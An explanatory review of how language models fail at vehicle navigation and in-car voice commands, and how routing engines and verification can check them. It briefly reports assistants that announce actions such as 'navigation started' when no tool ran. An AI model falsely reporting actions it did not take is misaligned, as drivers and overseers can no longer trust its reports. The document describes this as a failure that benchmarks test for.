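# Grounding and verifying language model outputs in vehicle navigation and other safety-critical embedded systems

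## Background: what language models do in vehicles and what can be checked

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers questions and can turn requests into commands for other software. Since 2024, carmakers have built these models into in-car voice assistants, which drivers use to find restaurants, set destinations, ask about warning lights and switch equipment on and off. Researchers have also tried using them to plan routes, describe road scenes and generate movement commands for cars, drones and ground robots.

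A modern car contains many safety-critical embedded systems, which are built-in computers whose failure can injure people. The brakes and headlights depend on them. Engineers normally write the software for these systems to a specification, so they can predict what it will do with each kind of input. No one has such a specification for a language model, which accepts any sentence and may reply with almost any other. Most of the replies are good, which makes the bad ones harder to notice. A carmaker that wants to use a model where its mistakes could be dangerous has to decide what other data or software will catch them.

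### Language models in cars, 2024 to 2026

Volkswagen showed its first vehicles with ChatGPT in the voice assistant at the CES electronics fair in January 2024. Volkswagen Group said at the launch that its existing assistant, IDA, handled vehicle functions and destination search, and forwarded only the requests it could not answer to ChatGPT. According to Volkswagen, ChatGPT had no access to vehicle data. The company suggested using it for questions about tourist sights, past football tournaments and maths problems. Chen, Su and colleagues noted in *Can LLMs plan paths in the real world?* (2024) that Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Hyundai had also announced plans for assistants built on language models. Mercedes-Benz has since worked on a small model that runs on the car's own hardware.

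Deployment grew in the spring of 2026. On 28 April GM (2026) announced that Google's Gemini model would come to Cadillac, Chevrolet, Buick and GMC vehicles from model year 2022 onwards, about four million of them in the United States. Two days later Agnihotri (2026), in *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter*, described the wider programme, in which Gemini replaces Google Assistant in cars whose dashboard runs Google's software, including cars already on the road. Polestar began its American rollout the same day, according to S&P Global's *Polestar starts rolling out Gemini in models with Google built-in*. In June, Ubergizmo's *Gemini AI Officially Rolls Out To Android Automotive* (2026) reported that Volvo owners appeared to be among the first to receive the update on Android Automotive.

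These assistants have access to more of the car than ChatGPT did in a Volkswagen. Gemini draws on Google Maps and the manufacturer's manual, can report the battery level, and turns on the defroster when a driver complains of fog. GM nevertheless wants its own assistant as well. Its product manager for voice services, Anna Santos, argues that software at the top layer of a vehicle is limited in what it can do, and *GM to Build It's Own AI in-Dash Assistant* (Walford, 2026) gives GM's example of something beyond that limit: one spoken "kids setting" that locks the doors, softens the ride and adjusts seats and climate together. GM presented this OnStar AI Assistant on 21 October 2026. It will come first to the 2027 Cadillac Lyriq, through a software update "in the coming months", according to *GM's OnStar AI Assistant Debuts In The 2027 Cadillac Lyriq* (Dnistran). It reads tyre pressure, charging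 status and projected range, operates features such as the charge port and glove box, and passes the driver to a human adviser when it has no clear answer.

### How a model produces a sentence

Language models work on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model converts the tokens it has received into numbers, passes these through a very large set of fixed numerical weights, and ends with a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again for the next. The probability of a whole reply of n tokens is the product of the steps:

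P(reply) = P(token 1 | request) × P(token 2 | request, token 1) × … × P(token n | request, tokens 1 to n−1)

Suppose the text so far reads "Merge onto I-95". The next token might be "North" or "South", and the training text contains both continuations many thousands of times. The surrounding words make one more likely than the other, but no term in the formula represents the car's position or the road. The weights stopped changing when training ended, so they contain no information about a bridge that closed last week. If the software wrongly picks "South", every later step treats "South" as given, and the remaining directions will tend to be consistent with the mistake.

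Engineers can make a language model always choose the most likely next token by setting its temperature to zero. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this setting to reduce random variation when testing models on vehicle commands. Answers produced this way are more repeatable but can still be wrong.

During a conversation, map or sensor data can affect the output only if other software adds it to the model's input. The model then computes its probabilities from both the request and the data. This usually helps a great deal, but it does not guarantee that the model will copy the data correctly.

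### Four jobs

Language models do various jobs in and around vehicles, and their errors affect driving more directly in some jobs than in others. The effect is least direct when a model answers questions. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant how to switch on adaptive cruise control in bad weather. This system keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The bad answer explains how to activate it, and every sentence may be true, but the answer leaves out the warning that weather can obstruct the system.

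The assistants in that competition retrieved passages from the car's manual before answering, but they still omitted warnings. Four teams wrote programs to search for questions that would cause these omissions. Even with the organisers' simple baseline, which asked natural-sounding questions about randomly chosen warnings, BMW's own system failed on 20 to 24% of the questions. The figure is approximate because another language model graded the answers and made some errors. In this use, an answer can cause harm only if the driver believes it and acts on it.

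Turning speech into tool calls removes that step. A tool call is a structured request from a language model to other software, such as a map search or a command to the heating. On 25 February 2026, a Lynk & Co car in China hit a highway guardrail after its voice system turned off the headlights in response to a request to turn off the reading lights, according to Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026). The driver reportedly asked for the headlights to be turned back on and was told that the operation could not be completed. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* adds that owners of Zeekr and Deepal cars then tried the command "turn off all lights" and found that it worked on their cars too. Lynk & Co added a fixed rule that drivers can switch off the headlights of a moving car only by hand, according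 to a statement by the company's Mu Jun quoted in Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026). An industry expert told the same paper that the fault lay in voice recognition and control logic. None of these accounts identifies a language model as the part that failed, but a language model that issued the same tool call would have had the same effect.

The right tool call also depends on facts that are not in the spoken command. Unlocking the doors is harmless in a car park but dangerous at highway speed. Afroze and colleagues wrote 202 such scenarios and gave five models the command, the speaker's role, the state of the car and the list of available tools. Each model chose among seven decisions, including carrying out the command, refusing, asking for clarification and leaving the driver to do the action manually. Carrying out the command immediately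 was wrong in 161 of the scenarios, and the three strongest models, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini, made that mistake in two or three of them. The study assumed a perfect transcript, so speech recognition errors would add to these failures. Afroze and colleagues conclude that an independent layer has to check permissions and vehicle state before any function runs.

In the third job the model writes the directions itself. Chen and colleagues asked three language models from 2024 for turn-by-turn routes from a university car park in Virginia. When asked for a paintball centre near Leesburg, one model gave a nonexistent street address in Amissville, about 50 miles away. Another kind of error was sending the driver onto I-95 South instead of I-95 North. None of the models was working from a map, and Chen and colleagues stress that none warned the user of this before giving directions. A driver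 following such a route relies directly on the model's output, but may still notice an error from road signs or common sense.

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and text and outputs motion, such as a planned path for the next few seconds. If roadworks have shifted a lane to the left behind a row of cones, a model trained mostly on roads where cars follow the painted lines may produce a path along the old lane and through the cones. The car begins to follow that path at once unless another program rejects it.

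The order is approximate, because a tool call can do more damage than bad directions if the tool controls something important enough, as with the headlights.

### Infotainment computers and the ones that steer and brake

In most cars, the infotainment computer handles maps, music, calls and the voice assistant, while separate computers control motion, including braking. GM's update notices for the 2026 Cadillac Lyriq show this division. One lists changes to automatic emergency braking and to Super Cruise, GM's hands-free driving system, under an "ADAS Compute Platform" (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems). Another lists a body control module together with fixes to the daytime running lamps and the heating. Gemini arrives through the infotainment system. Waymo's driverless Ojai vehicles are the clearest example of the separation. Passengers can ask Gemini to change the cabin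 temperature or talk about a monument, but it works "entirely independently" of the driving software, according to Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026).

Lamps, wipers, defrosters and door locks fall between the two. They look like comfort features but can affect safety when it is dark or raining, and voice assistants already operate several of them. Internet Info Agency (2026), a trade outlet, blames the Lynk & Co crash partly on a centralised electronic design that did not at first isolate permissions for safety-critical functions. That is a single source and not a strong one, but the industry is moving towards centralised designs. GM plans to introduce one central computing platform from 2028, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to S&P Global's *GM to introduce centralized vehicle computing platform in 2028* (2025). When functions share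 a computer, software permissions have to provide the isolation that separate hardware units provided before, and under safety standards the maker is expected to show that they do.

An assistant that cannot control the brakes can still cause harm, because the driver may act on its errors. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), a paper on checking in-car assistants, describes the user as a driver "whose attention is limited", and a wrong destination takes up some of that attention as the driver glances at the screen, repeats the request, and glances again. A wrong turn can be worse than a delay if the assistant directs the driver up a motorway exit ramp. Most people would see the signs, but a tired driver at night in an unfamiliar town might not.

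A route that is correct for a car can be wrong for a truck. For example, a truck four metres high will hit a bridge with 3.5 metres of clearance that a family car can pass under. The error occurs when the route is calculated without the vehicle's height, which an assistant would have to get from the driver or the vehicle. GM's announcement recommends Gemini to landscapers, technicians and long-haul operators for planning their day, with examples about fuel prices and trailer parking, but none of the examples mentions vehicle height.

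### Hallucination, grounding and verification

Suppose a driver says "take me to the Miller Gap trailhead", an invented name for a small car park at the start of a footpath. A language model with no map replies with five confident directions, ending with a left turn onto Miller Gap Road. That road does not exist, and the car park is on the other side of the ridge. This is a hallucination, a fluent output that states something false or unsupported. Even if the road existed, the directions would be unsupported, because the model had no map to base them on.

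An assistant can also hallucinate actions, for example by announcing "navigation started" when no navigation software has received a request. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* describes CAR-bench, a test for in-car assistants that uses "hallucination" in this sense. The test requires the assistant to admit when a tool or a piece of information is missing and not invent a result.

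Grounding means making an output depend on external data, such as a map or a sensor reading, and not only on what the model learned in training. For the trailhead, the model sends the name to a map search, receives an entry with coordinates, and passes the coordinates to the routing engine, the conventional software that computes a route. Gemini does the first part of this when it looks up stops in Google Maps. An engineer can test whether an answer is grounded by changing the map entry and seeing whether the answer changes. A grounded answer can still be wrong if the map is out of date, or if the search returns two trailheads called Miller Gap in neighbouring counties and the model chooses the wrong one.

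Verification means checking a finished output against data or rules that the model did not produce. A separate program could check whether each road named in the five directions exists, whether each one meets the next, and whether the last point lies within, say, 200 metres of the trailhead's coordinates. Miller Gap Road would fail the first check regardless of whether the directions came from a map search or from the model's memory. Asking the same model whether it is sure would not count as verification, because the same weights produce both answers.

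The errors a verifier can catch depend on the data it compares the output with. If the model picks the Miller Gap in the wrong county, and the program takes the coordinates from that same entry, the route passes all of these checks because the roads are real, they connect, and they end at a trailhead with the right name. The car can determine which trailhead the driver meant only by asking the driver.

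## What goes wrong when a model writes directions from memory

A language model with no map connected to it will still give directions when asked. The list looks like the output of a navigation app, with road names, exit numbers and an estimated driving time. Most of the roads on it exist, but the directions may be impossible to follow. Chen and colleagues, whose 2024 study is the source of the false address and the wrong turn onto I-95 described above, checked whole journeys against the real roads.

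### Six routes from one campus

Researchers tested GPT-4, Google's Gemini and Mistral 7B, a model small enough to download, on three drives and three walks starting at George Mason University in Virginia. The drives went to a garage at the Washington Nationals' baseball stadium (21 miles), the paintball centre near Leesburg (30.2 miles) and Shot Tower State Park in rural Virginia (291.4 miles). Each driving request set a time condition, such as arriving two hours before a game. The walks led to other university buildings, and the models had to describe the routes by landmarks for someone who cannot read road signs. In seven of the nine driving cases, the researchers had to ask at least one follow-up question to get a usable reply.

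The navigation app Waze supplied the reference route for the drives. For the walks, the researchers followed the instructions on foot and checked, for instance, whether a building described as having a glass front had one.

The researchers counted an error as major if it could take the traveller somewhere else entirely. On the drives, this meant a long gap between two roads that the directions treated as joined, a turn onto a highway in the wrong direction, or a wrong or missing exit. On the walks, it meant a gap of three or more buildings, a route that never reached its destination, or a landmark that did not exist or did not match its description. Minor errors were local ones that a person could probably fix by reading signs or asking, such as a half-mile gap between the car park and the next street. The researchers measured a gap by the shortest real path across it. One gap in Gemini's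 directions, between University Drive and state route 28, was 8.8 miles long.

Each table cell lists major errors, then minor errors. The brackets give the total length of the gaps in miles and note when a route ended more than a mile from its destination.

| Route | GPT-4 | Gemini | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the stadium | 8 / 4 (10.4) | 9 / 3 (16.2) | 4 / 7 (3.4) |
| Drive to the paintball centre | 5 / 5 (4.2) | 5 / 3 (28.0, not reached) | 11 / 4 (83.3, not reached) |
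| Drive to the state park | 8 / 6 (22.3, not reached) | 12 / 5 (162.3, not reached) | 10 / 4 (278.9, not reached) |
| Short walk | 2 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| Medium walk | 4 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 6 / 0 |
| Long walk | 6 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 5 / 1 |

Of the 72 major errors on the drives, 38 were gaps and 22 were turns in the wrong direction. Seven of the nine written routes had fewer turns than the Waze route. GPT-4's route to the paintball centre, for example, had 7 turns, while Waze's had 18. This suggests that the models tended to name the big roads and leave out the small ones that join them. Chen and colleagues also rated how well a driver would need to know the area to arrive despite the errors. Drivers who need a map are the most likely to ask for directions, but only one of the nine routes, Mistral's to the stadium, would have been good enough for them.

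The invented address in Amissville came from Mistral, which placed the paintball centre at "15540 Hogsback Rd". The real centre is on Hogback Mountain Road. The researchers had written "Hogsback" in their prompt, so the invented street name may come from that spelling. GPT-4 met two of the three time conditions, and the other models met none. Chen and colleagues scored the time conditions separately from the route, so a sensible departure time counted as a success even when the directions were broken.

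The study covered only six routes from one campus, and its models are now long out of date. Gemini could return a link to Google Maps but could not get written directions from the service, so its routes came from memory, like those of the other two models.

The paper is also inconsistent in places. Its abstract says that all the models made numerous errors in all scenarios, but its results show Gemini making one minor error and no major ones on the medium walk. Two of the totals for the state park are one higher than the sum of their categories. A bigger problem is that the paper counts route distance in two ways. For the route to the paintball centre, GPT-4's figure of 39.1 miles includes the gaps, but Gemini's figure of 6 miles must exclude them, because its gaps total 28 miles. It is therefore unclear how long Gemini's "462.2-mile" route to the state park was, and Chen and colleagues use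 that figure to argue that a simple distance check would catch absurd routes.

None of this changes the main result, since each of the nine drives contained at least four major errors. The rankings of the models are much less certain. Each model came first on at least one route, which is weak support for the paper's suggestion that smaller, specialised models may be the better approach.

### A model trained on Manhattan taxi trips

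Chen and colleagues could see GPT-4's mistakes but not what it had learned about Virginia's roads. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) controlled all the training data. They took the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a road graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a string of compass moves such as "N, NE, E". Then they trained models of the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to predict the next move. The models never received a map, so they could learn about the streets only from these sequences.

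One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes calculated with altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random routes through the city. On ordinary trips, between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path on 97% of trips that were not in its training data.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models' outputs were consistent with any single street map. Suppose two taxis reach the same intersection by different roads and are heading for the same place. The streets ahead of them are identical, so any route open to one taxi must be open to the other. A model with a perfect map would score 1. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the second model's routes, it contained streets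 that ran in physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets.

This matters to drivers because the model handled detours badly. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's move with a random legal one and let the model continue from there. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route model's trips were valid. This fell to 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, to 8% at 10%, and to zero at 50%.

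When each turn had a 1% chance of a forced detour, about 31% of the trips failed. Routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so about 32% of such routes (1 − 0.99³⁸) would include at least one detour. This rough calculation suggests that a single forced detour was usually enough to make a trip fail. Navigation software would look up the taxi's new position on the road graph and recalculate the route. The model's training data showed streets almost entirely as parts of efficient trips, so it provided little information about how to continue once a trip stopped being efficient.

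The model trained on random wanderings coped far better. 97% of its trips were valid when the chance of a detour was 50%, and 74% were valid when it was 75%. It also had a better map than Vafa and colleagues concluded. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the numbers inside this model while it produced routes. For 99.6% of intersections, they could use those numbers to identify the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy. When they replaced the numbers for one intersection with those for another, the next move was usually correct for the new location, so the model was using this information to choose its turns.

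The model's errors came mostly from losing track of which intersection it had reached. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of numbers. Late in a long trip, when the destination is still far away, the pattern for the current intersection can become so weak that the pattern for a different one dominates. The model then produces a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the current one. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every move, the share of trips with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

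The criticism still holds for the model trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same position test to it, and only 12.7% of intersections passed. Real drivers seldom wander at random, so records of real trips would look more like this weaker model's training data.

A general-purpose language model is a harder case than either. The smallest of the taxi datasets contained 2.9 million routes through one part of one city. For the roads around Leesburg, GPT-4 presumably had only scattered addresses, business listings and descriptions to learn from. The comparison is an analogy, because GPT-4 is much larger and learned from very different text, but it shows how a model can produce a series of plausible turns that don't form a route.

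### Newer models still misplace the destination

Later studies together cover wrong locations, wrong directions and roads that do not join, but not motorway exits. None of them repeats the 2024 task of writing directions for a complete drive.

*LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng et al., 2026) tested current models on 70 questions about West Lafayette, Indiana, without giving them any tools. The models had to give either the coordinates of a named place to within 50 metres or the road distance between two places to within 1%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 12.0%, GPT-6 Sol 11.5% and the lighter GPT-6 Luna 3.1%. No model got more than 13.3% right on either kind of question.

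Those standards are strict, since a car that stops 60 metres from the right pharmacy is close enough to be useful. But in a smaller trial across four cities, Choudhary and colleagues found typical errors of hundreds of metres to several kilometres when two of the models had to locate a place or identify one from its coordinates. Results were generally worse in West Lafayette and Indianapolis than in Chicago and New York. This fits the Amissville mistake, since few people write about a paintball centre outside a small town.

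The models were also poor at judging direction. When asked which of eight compass directions led from one place to another, GPT-6 Luna was right 20% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 40%, against 12.5% for guessing. Raising GPT-6 Luna's reasoning effort from low to high only moved its overall score from 3.1% to 4.3%, because reasoning cannot recover an address that the model never learned. The benchmark covers only one city and asks for the length of a route, not its turns, so a newer model might still be better than GPT-4 at connecting roads into a route.

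### Joining the roads is hard even with the facts supplied

*TurnBack* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a task that needs little memory. Each model was given the directions for a walk and asked for directions back to the start, using 36,000 walks in 12 cities. Software then traced each reply on a map and checked whether it ended within 20 metres of the starting point. The best result on the easy walks, which average fewer than five turns, was 14.46%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the hard walks, which average 13 turns, no model reached 1%.

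One cause is that, when reversing a route, the models tended to swap the direction words and leave the rest of the sentence alone. "Turn left and walk 500 metres southeast" became "turn right and walk 500 metres northwest". On the way back, the walker covers those 500 metres before reaching the corner, so the turn should come after the walk. Luo and colleagues wrote their prompt to discourage this. They also found that the models assigned high probabilities to the direction words in their wrong answers. Some of the failures may come from the tracing software, which has to interpret the replies.

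Models also make these errors when given a picture of the map. *CartoMapQA* (2025) tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on planning routes from map images. The most common fault, at 26%, was a step between two roads that do not meet, the same kind of gap that Chen and colleagues had measured a year earlier. Misread or invented road names made up 17%. The fault most likely to kill someone, driving the wrong way along a one-way street, was rare, at 2%.

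Malek, Choukrani and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-BabyBench*, simplified the task further. Their test world is a grid described entirely in text, with the rules and the coordinates of every object in the prompt, so the model does not have to remember a place or read a picture. In one task the model receives a list of moves and has to work out where they lead. In another it has to write the moves that reach a goal. The 2026 version of the study covers several recent models, and the strongest were good at following moves. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, gave the correct end position 98.0% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 92.1%. Writing the moves was harder, and success depended heavily on how many the goal required:

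| Moves needed | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 99.7% | 88.2% | 61.4% |
| 11 to 15 | 92.9% | 88.1% | 19.6% |
| 16 to 20 | 76.9% | 72.1% | 17.7% |
| 21 to 30 | 48.1% | 59.6% | 8.2% |
| More than 30 | 22.2% | 36.4% | 6.1% |

Some decline is inevitable as plans get longer. If each step is correct with probability q, and errors are independent, all n steps are correct with probability qⁿ, which shrinks as n grows. But this explains very little of the decline here. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 99.7% of plans of up to 10 moves. At the same error rate per move, it should succeed on about 99% of 25-move plans, but it succeeded on only 48.1% of plans of 21 to 30 moves.

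The Claude models' written reasoning suggests a better explanation. The models proposed an L-shaped path, checked it for obstacles, and shifted it by a row or column if it was blocked. This works well over short distances, but over longer ones there may be no clear L-shaped path, and the right plan may begin by moving away from the goal, as a driver must do to reach a bridge. When the models did succeed, their plans were close to the shortest possible, which makes sense if they either found the direct route or failed.

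In *Look Further Ahead*, Aghzal, Plaku and Yao (2024) had already found that GPT-4's success rate on 25-by-25 grids fell as paths got longer, and fell faster in mazes that required frequent turns. The pattern has lasted through two years of new models, although the best now handle short plans almost perfectly. Malek and colleagues left the models' extended-reasoning settings at their defaults, and more computation might let the models manage longer plans. The percentages are for moves on a grid, so they don't estimate success rates for driving directions.

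### When the model can see the street

Written directions are fixed once the driver sets off, whereas a model that receives new images along the way has a chance to notice a mistake. *Can MLLMs Find Their Way in a City?* (Dalal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this second kind of navigation with CityNav, a set of 400 walks of about two kilometres in New York, Tokyo, Vienna and São Paulo. At each intersection the model received street photographs and chose which way to go, without a map, satellite positioning or directions. GPT-5 reached the destination on 54% of the New York walks, but on only 10% in Tokyo, 11% in Vienna and 7% in São Paulo.

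Even the New York figure overstates how well the model chooses directions. Dalal and colleagues counted a choice as correct if it shortened the remaining walk, and only 56% of GPT-5's choices did. The average New York walk has 44 decision points, but the rules allowed 150, so the model had plenty of room to make wrong turns and recover. A driver following a list of turns has much less room for error.

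Then Dalal and colleagues had the models write down the exact destination, their estimated current position and walking directions from one to the other, and gave them a record of their earlier decisions. GPT-5's success rose to 94% in New York, 56% in Vienna, 30% in Tokyo and 29% in São Paulo. This is the best evidence that directions from memory can be useful. In a famous city with a regular grid and legible street signs, models can recall much of the layout, and fresh photographs help to correct the rest. In the other cities the method still often failed. Sometimes the model walked in loops, and sometimes it kept to its original plan when the photographs no longer matched it.

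*UrbanGround* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also gave models a map. The models walked through a detailed simulation of Hong Kong and could open the map to see their position, but it showed no calculated route. When the destination was close and visible from the start, the best model reached it 81.3% of the time. On routes several streets long, all twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, succeeded between 0% and 5% of the time. Human testers completed every task within the same step limit. More than half of the long attempts ended closer to the goal than they began, so the models often had the general direction right but failed to find streets that led there. Some failures came from clumsy walking, such as repeatedly pushing against an obstacle, which would not affect a model that only writes directions.

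Ju and colleagues also closed paths partway through some of the walks. The models received one notice of the closure, and the closed section stayed marked on the map. No model's arrival rate exceeded 3.3%, but few attempts would have succeeded even without a closure, so how often the models avoided the closed path is a better measure of how they handled it. Claude Opus 5 avoided it most often, in 46.7% of its attempts, and nine of the twelve models did so in 20% or fewer.

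## Letting a routing engine compute the route

The models in these tests failed mostly at joining roads into a route, a task conventional software has handled for decades. A routing engine builds routes only from connected segments in its map, so it cannot leave an 8.8-mile gap between two roads. When a car has such an engine, the language model's main task is to turn the driver's words into a tool call.

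### From the request to the spoken answer

Suppose a driver says "take me to the Miller Gap trailhead, and avoid toll roads". The request passes through five stages:

| Stage | What does the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Speech recognition | The sentence as text |
| Tool call | Language model | destination: "Miller Gap trailhead"; avoid: tolls |
| Name matching | Map search | One map entry, with an identifier and coordinates |
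| Path search | Routing engine | A list of connected road segments, 34 minutes in total |
| Wording | Language model or fixed templates | "Starting navigation to Miller Gap trailhead, 34 minutes" |

The model fills in the tool call's named fields, called arguments, and ordinary software reads them. Google's *Maps Experience agent tools* are map functions for any language model. One tool turns place names into identifiers called place IDs, and another computes a route between two places, including any intermediate stops in the request.

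The model may have to copy the place ID from one tool's result into the next tool call, and it could garble the ID or make one up. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* describes checking software with 25 fixed checks, one of which concerns where identifiers came from. A check like this can reject a tool call if no earlier search returned its place ID.

### How the engine finds the shortest path

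The routing engine works on a road graph, a map stored as junctions and the road segments between them. Each segment has a direction and a weight, which may be its length or the usual time to drive it. Suppose the car is at junction A and the destination is at D. Driving from A to B takes 4 minutes, A to C takes 2, C to B takes 1, B to D takes 5, and C to D takes 8.

Dijkstra's algorithm keeps the shortest travel time found so far to each junction. At each step it picks the junction with the shortest time among those not yet final, makes that time final, and checks whether the roads leading out of that junction shorten the time to any others.

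| Junction made final | Best time to B | Best time to C | Best time to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0 minutes) | 4, from A | 2, from A | none yet |
| C (2 minutes) | 3, from C | final | 10, from C |
| B (3 minutes) | final | final | 8, from B |
| D (8 minutes) | final | final | final |

Tracing the last column back gives the route A, C, B, D, which takes 8 minutes. The two routes with one fewer junction take 9 and 10 minutes. The algorithm can make B's time final at 3 minutes because any other way to B would first pass through a junction that is already more than 3 minutes from A, and no road takes less than zero minutes.

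Dijkstra's algorithm searches in every direction. If there were a dead end, E, one minute behind the car, the algorithm would explore it before anything else. The A* algorithm (pronounced "A star") reduces this wasted work by ranking each junction n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the time from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the time still to go, such as the straight-line distance driven at the highest speed limit. Suppose the estimates are 8 minutes from E, 5 from C and 4 from B. E then scores 1 + 8 = 9. C scores 7, B scores 7 once the search has found the way through C, and D scores 8, so the search reaches D without exploring E.

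A* always finds the shortest path if its estimate is admissible, meaning that it never exceeds the true remaining cost. If the estimate from B were 8 minutes when the real drive takes 5, B would score 3 + 8 = 11. The direct road from C gives D a score of 10, so the search would stop there and return the 10-minute route instead of the 8-minute route through B.

Which route counts as "shortest" also depends on the engine's settings. *Cyclists route choice modeling from trip duration data in urban areas* (2025) describes two settings in the Open Source Routing Machine (OSRM), a free routing engine. "Fastest" uses an average speed for each segment, "shortest" uses only distance, and both respect restrictions such as roads closed to bicycles. An engine can handle "avoid toll roads" by leaving toll segments out of the search. If the road from C to B charges a toll, the best remaining route is A,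 B, D, which takes 9 minutes.

### Answering from retrieved text

A developer can also connect a model to map data without a routing engine, by fetching relevant text and adding it to the model's input. Marcelyn, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *PathGPT* with taxi trips in Beijing, Chengdu and Harbin. They turned each past trip into a short paragraph of road names and added the fastest and shortest routes between the same two points. For each new request, software retrieved the most similar paragraphs, and the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 used them to write a list of road names.

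When asked for the shortest route, the model named more of the correct roads with the retrieved text than without it. The share rose from 34.3% to 46.4% in Beijing, from 27.9% to 41.4% in Chengdu, and from 29.2% to 48.4% in Harbin. (The paper calls this measure precision, but its formula divides by the length of the correct route.) The model still missed more than half of the correct roads, and some of its routes led away from the destination.

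Marcelyn and colleagues computed the correct answers with Dijkstra's algorithm, so a tool call to that algorithm would have scored 100%. They used a language model because some preferences, such as for a scenic drive, are hard to express as a quantity to minimize, but they tested only fastest and shortest routes. When a model writes a route from retrieved text, the roads it names may not connect, even if every name is real.

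HERE Technologies (2026), a map company, makes a general argument against relying on retrieval. Its example is a driver who wants fuel before the motorway, at a station that a seven-metre van can enter. Software has to compute the route, find where it joins the motorway, search for stations before that point, remove those the van cannot enter, and rank the rest by driving time. In a second article, HERE Technologies (2026) accepts that retrieval reduces errors from outdated knowledge, such as recommending a restaurant that has closed, but knowing that a place exists does not show whether it is on the way.

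HERE therefore wants the model to pass the whole spatial question to other software. It calls this "offloading" and contrasts it with "grounding", meaning giving a model sources to check its own attempt against. This use of "grounding" is narrow, since a route computed from a map also depends on external data.

HERE sells a product that does this, HERE Location Reasoning, and neither article reports test results, but the PathGPT figures support HERE's main point. HERE's claim that offloading "removes the source of error" goes too far, because the model still has to put the van's length into the tool call. If the model omits the length, the software will compute the answer for the wrong vehicle.

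### Computing the route and wording it afterwards

When the engine computes the route and the language model only describes it, every segment of the route is in the map and connects to the next. No other permitted route on that map is better by the measure the engine optimizes, such as travel time. These guarantees apply to the destination and settings the engine received, which may not be the ones the driver asked for.

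*G-DRAGON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this design for a ground robot on a university campus. A typical instruction is to go to the library and find the person in a red jacket. A language model splits this into a journey and a search, and picks the library from the buildings in OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. The routing engine OSRM then computes the route. The robot follows it using a laser scanner, a camera and satellite positioning, and looks for the person when it arrives.

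The model can only choose a building that is on the map, though it may choose the wrong one. Software stores all the building names as a tree of tokens and, as the model writes its choice, sets the probability of any token that would not continue an existing name to zero.

In simulation, the robot reached the building in all 45 runs over 300 metres and in 43 of 45 over 800 metres. It also completed four real trials of 200 to 500 metres, but failed three of them when the researchers gave it only the destination's coordinates instead of a computed route. Four trials on one campus are few, but the failures show that the robot needed more than correct coordinates to navigate reliably.

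*WayTrace* (2026) uses a computed walking route to guide a model that issues movement commands. Software divides the route into steps and sends the nearby ones to the model with up to five camera images, at most once every two seconds. Each step is labelled as ahead, in progress or done, with a distance in metres, so the model does not have to track how far it has come. The model trained on random taxi routes had one main fault, which was losing track of its position.

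### Suggesting waypoints for a search algorithm

A model can also suggest a few waypoints to aim for while a search algorithm finds the path. *LLM-A\** (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,000 problems that used grid maps with barriers rather than road maps. When GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 wrote the whole path themselves, only 8 to 16% of the paths were valid. When they only suggested waypoints for A\*, all the paths were valid, because the search never steps through a barrier. These paths were on average about 2.5% longer than the shortest ones.

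LLM-A* was meant to make the search faster. It adds the distance to the current waypoint to the usual estimate, so the search heads for the waypoint first. The best version used 45% as many search operations as plain A*. Dynamic weighted A*, a conventional variant, used 61%, with paths only 0.24% longer than the shortest. The operation count leaves out the much larger calculation inside the language model, so LLM-A* probably doesn't save any computation overall on maps of this size.

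The added distance can make the estimate of the remaining trip too high, as with the 8 minutes from B. LLM-A* therefore doesn't guarantee the shortest path, though it does guarantee a valid one if one exists. About 90% of its paths were still the shortest.

A badly placed waypoint can draw the search into a detour, and Ha, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *MMP-A*, note that LLM-A* then sometimes performs worse than plain A*. They use a vision-language model to remove bad waypoints, and they reduce the influence of the later ones:

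new estimate = usual estimate + αᵏ × distance to the current waypoint

Here α is a number between 0 and 1, and k is the number of waypoints the search has already reached. If α is 0.5, the first waypoint counts in full, the second counts half and the third a quarter. Ha and colleagues prove that the new estimate exceeds the true remaining cost by at most αᵏ times the longest distance on the map. This limits the harm from late waypoints but not from the first, for which αᵏ is 1, so a misleading first waypoint keeps its full influence until the search reaches it.

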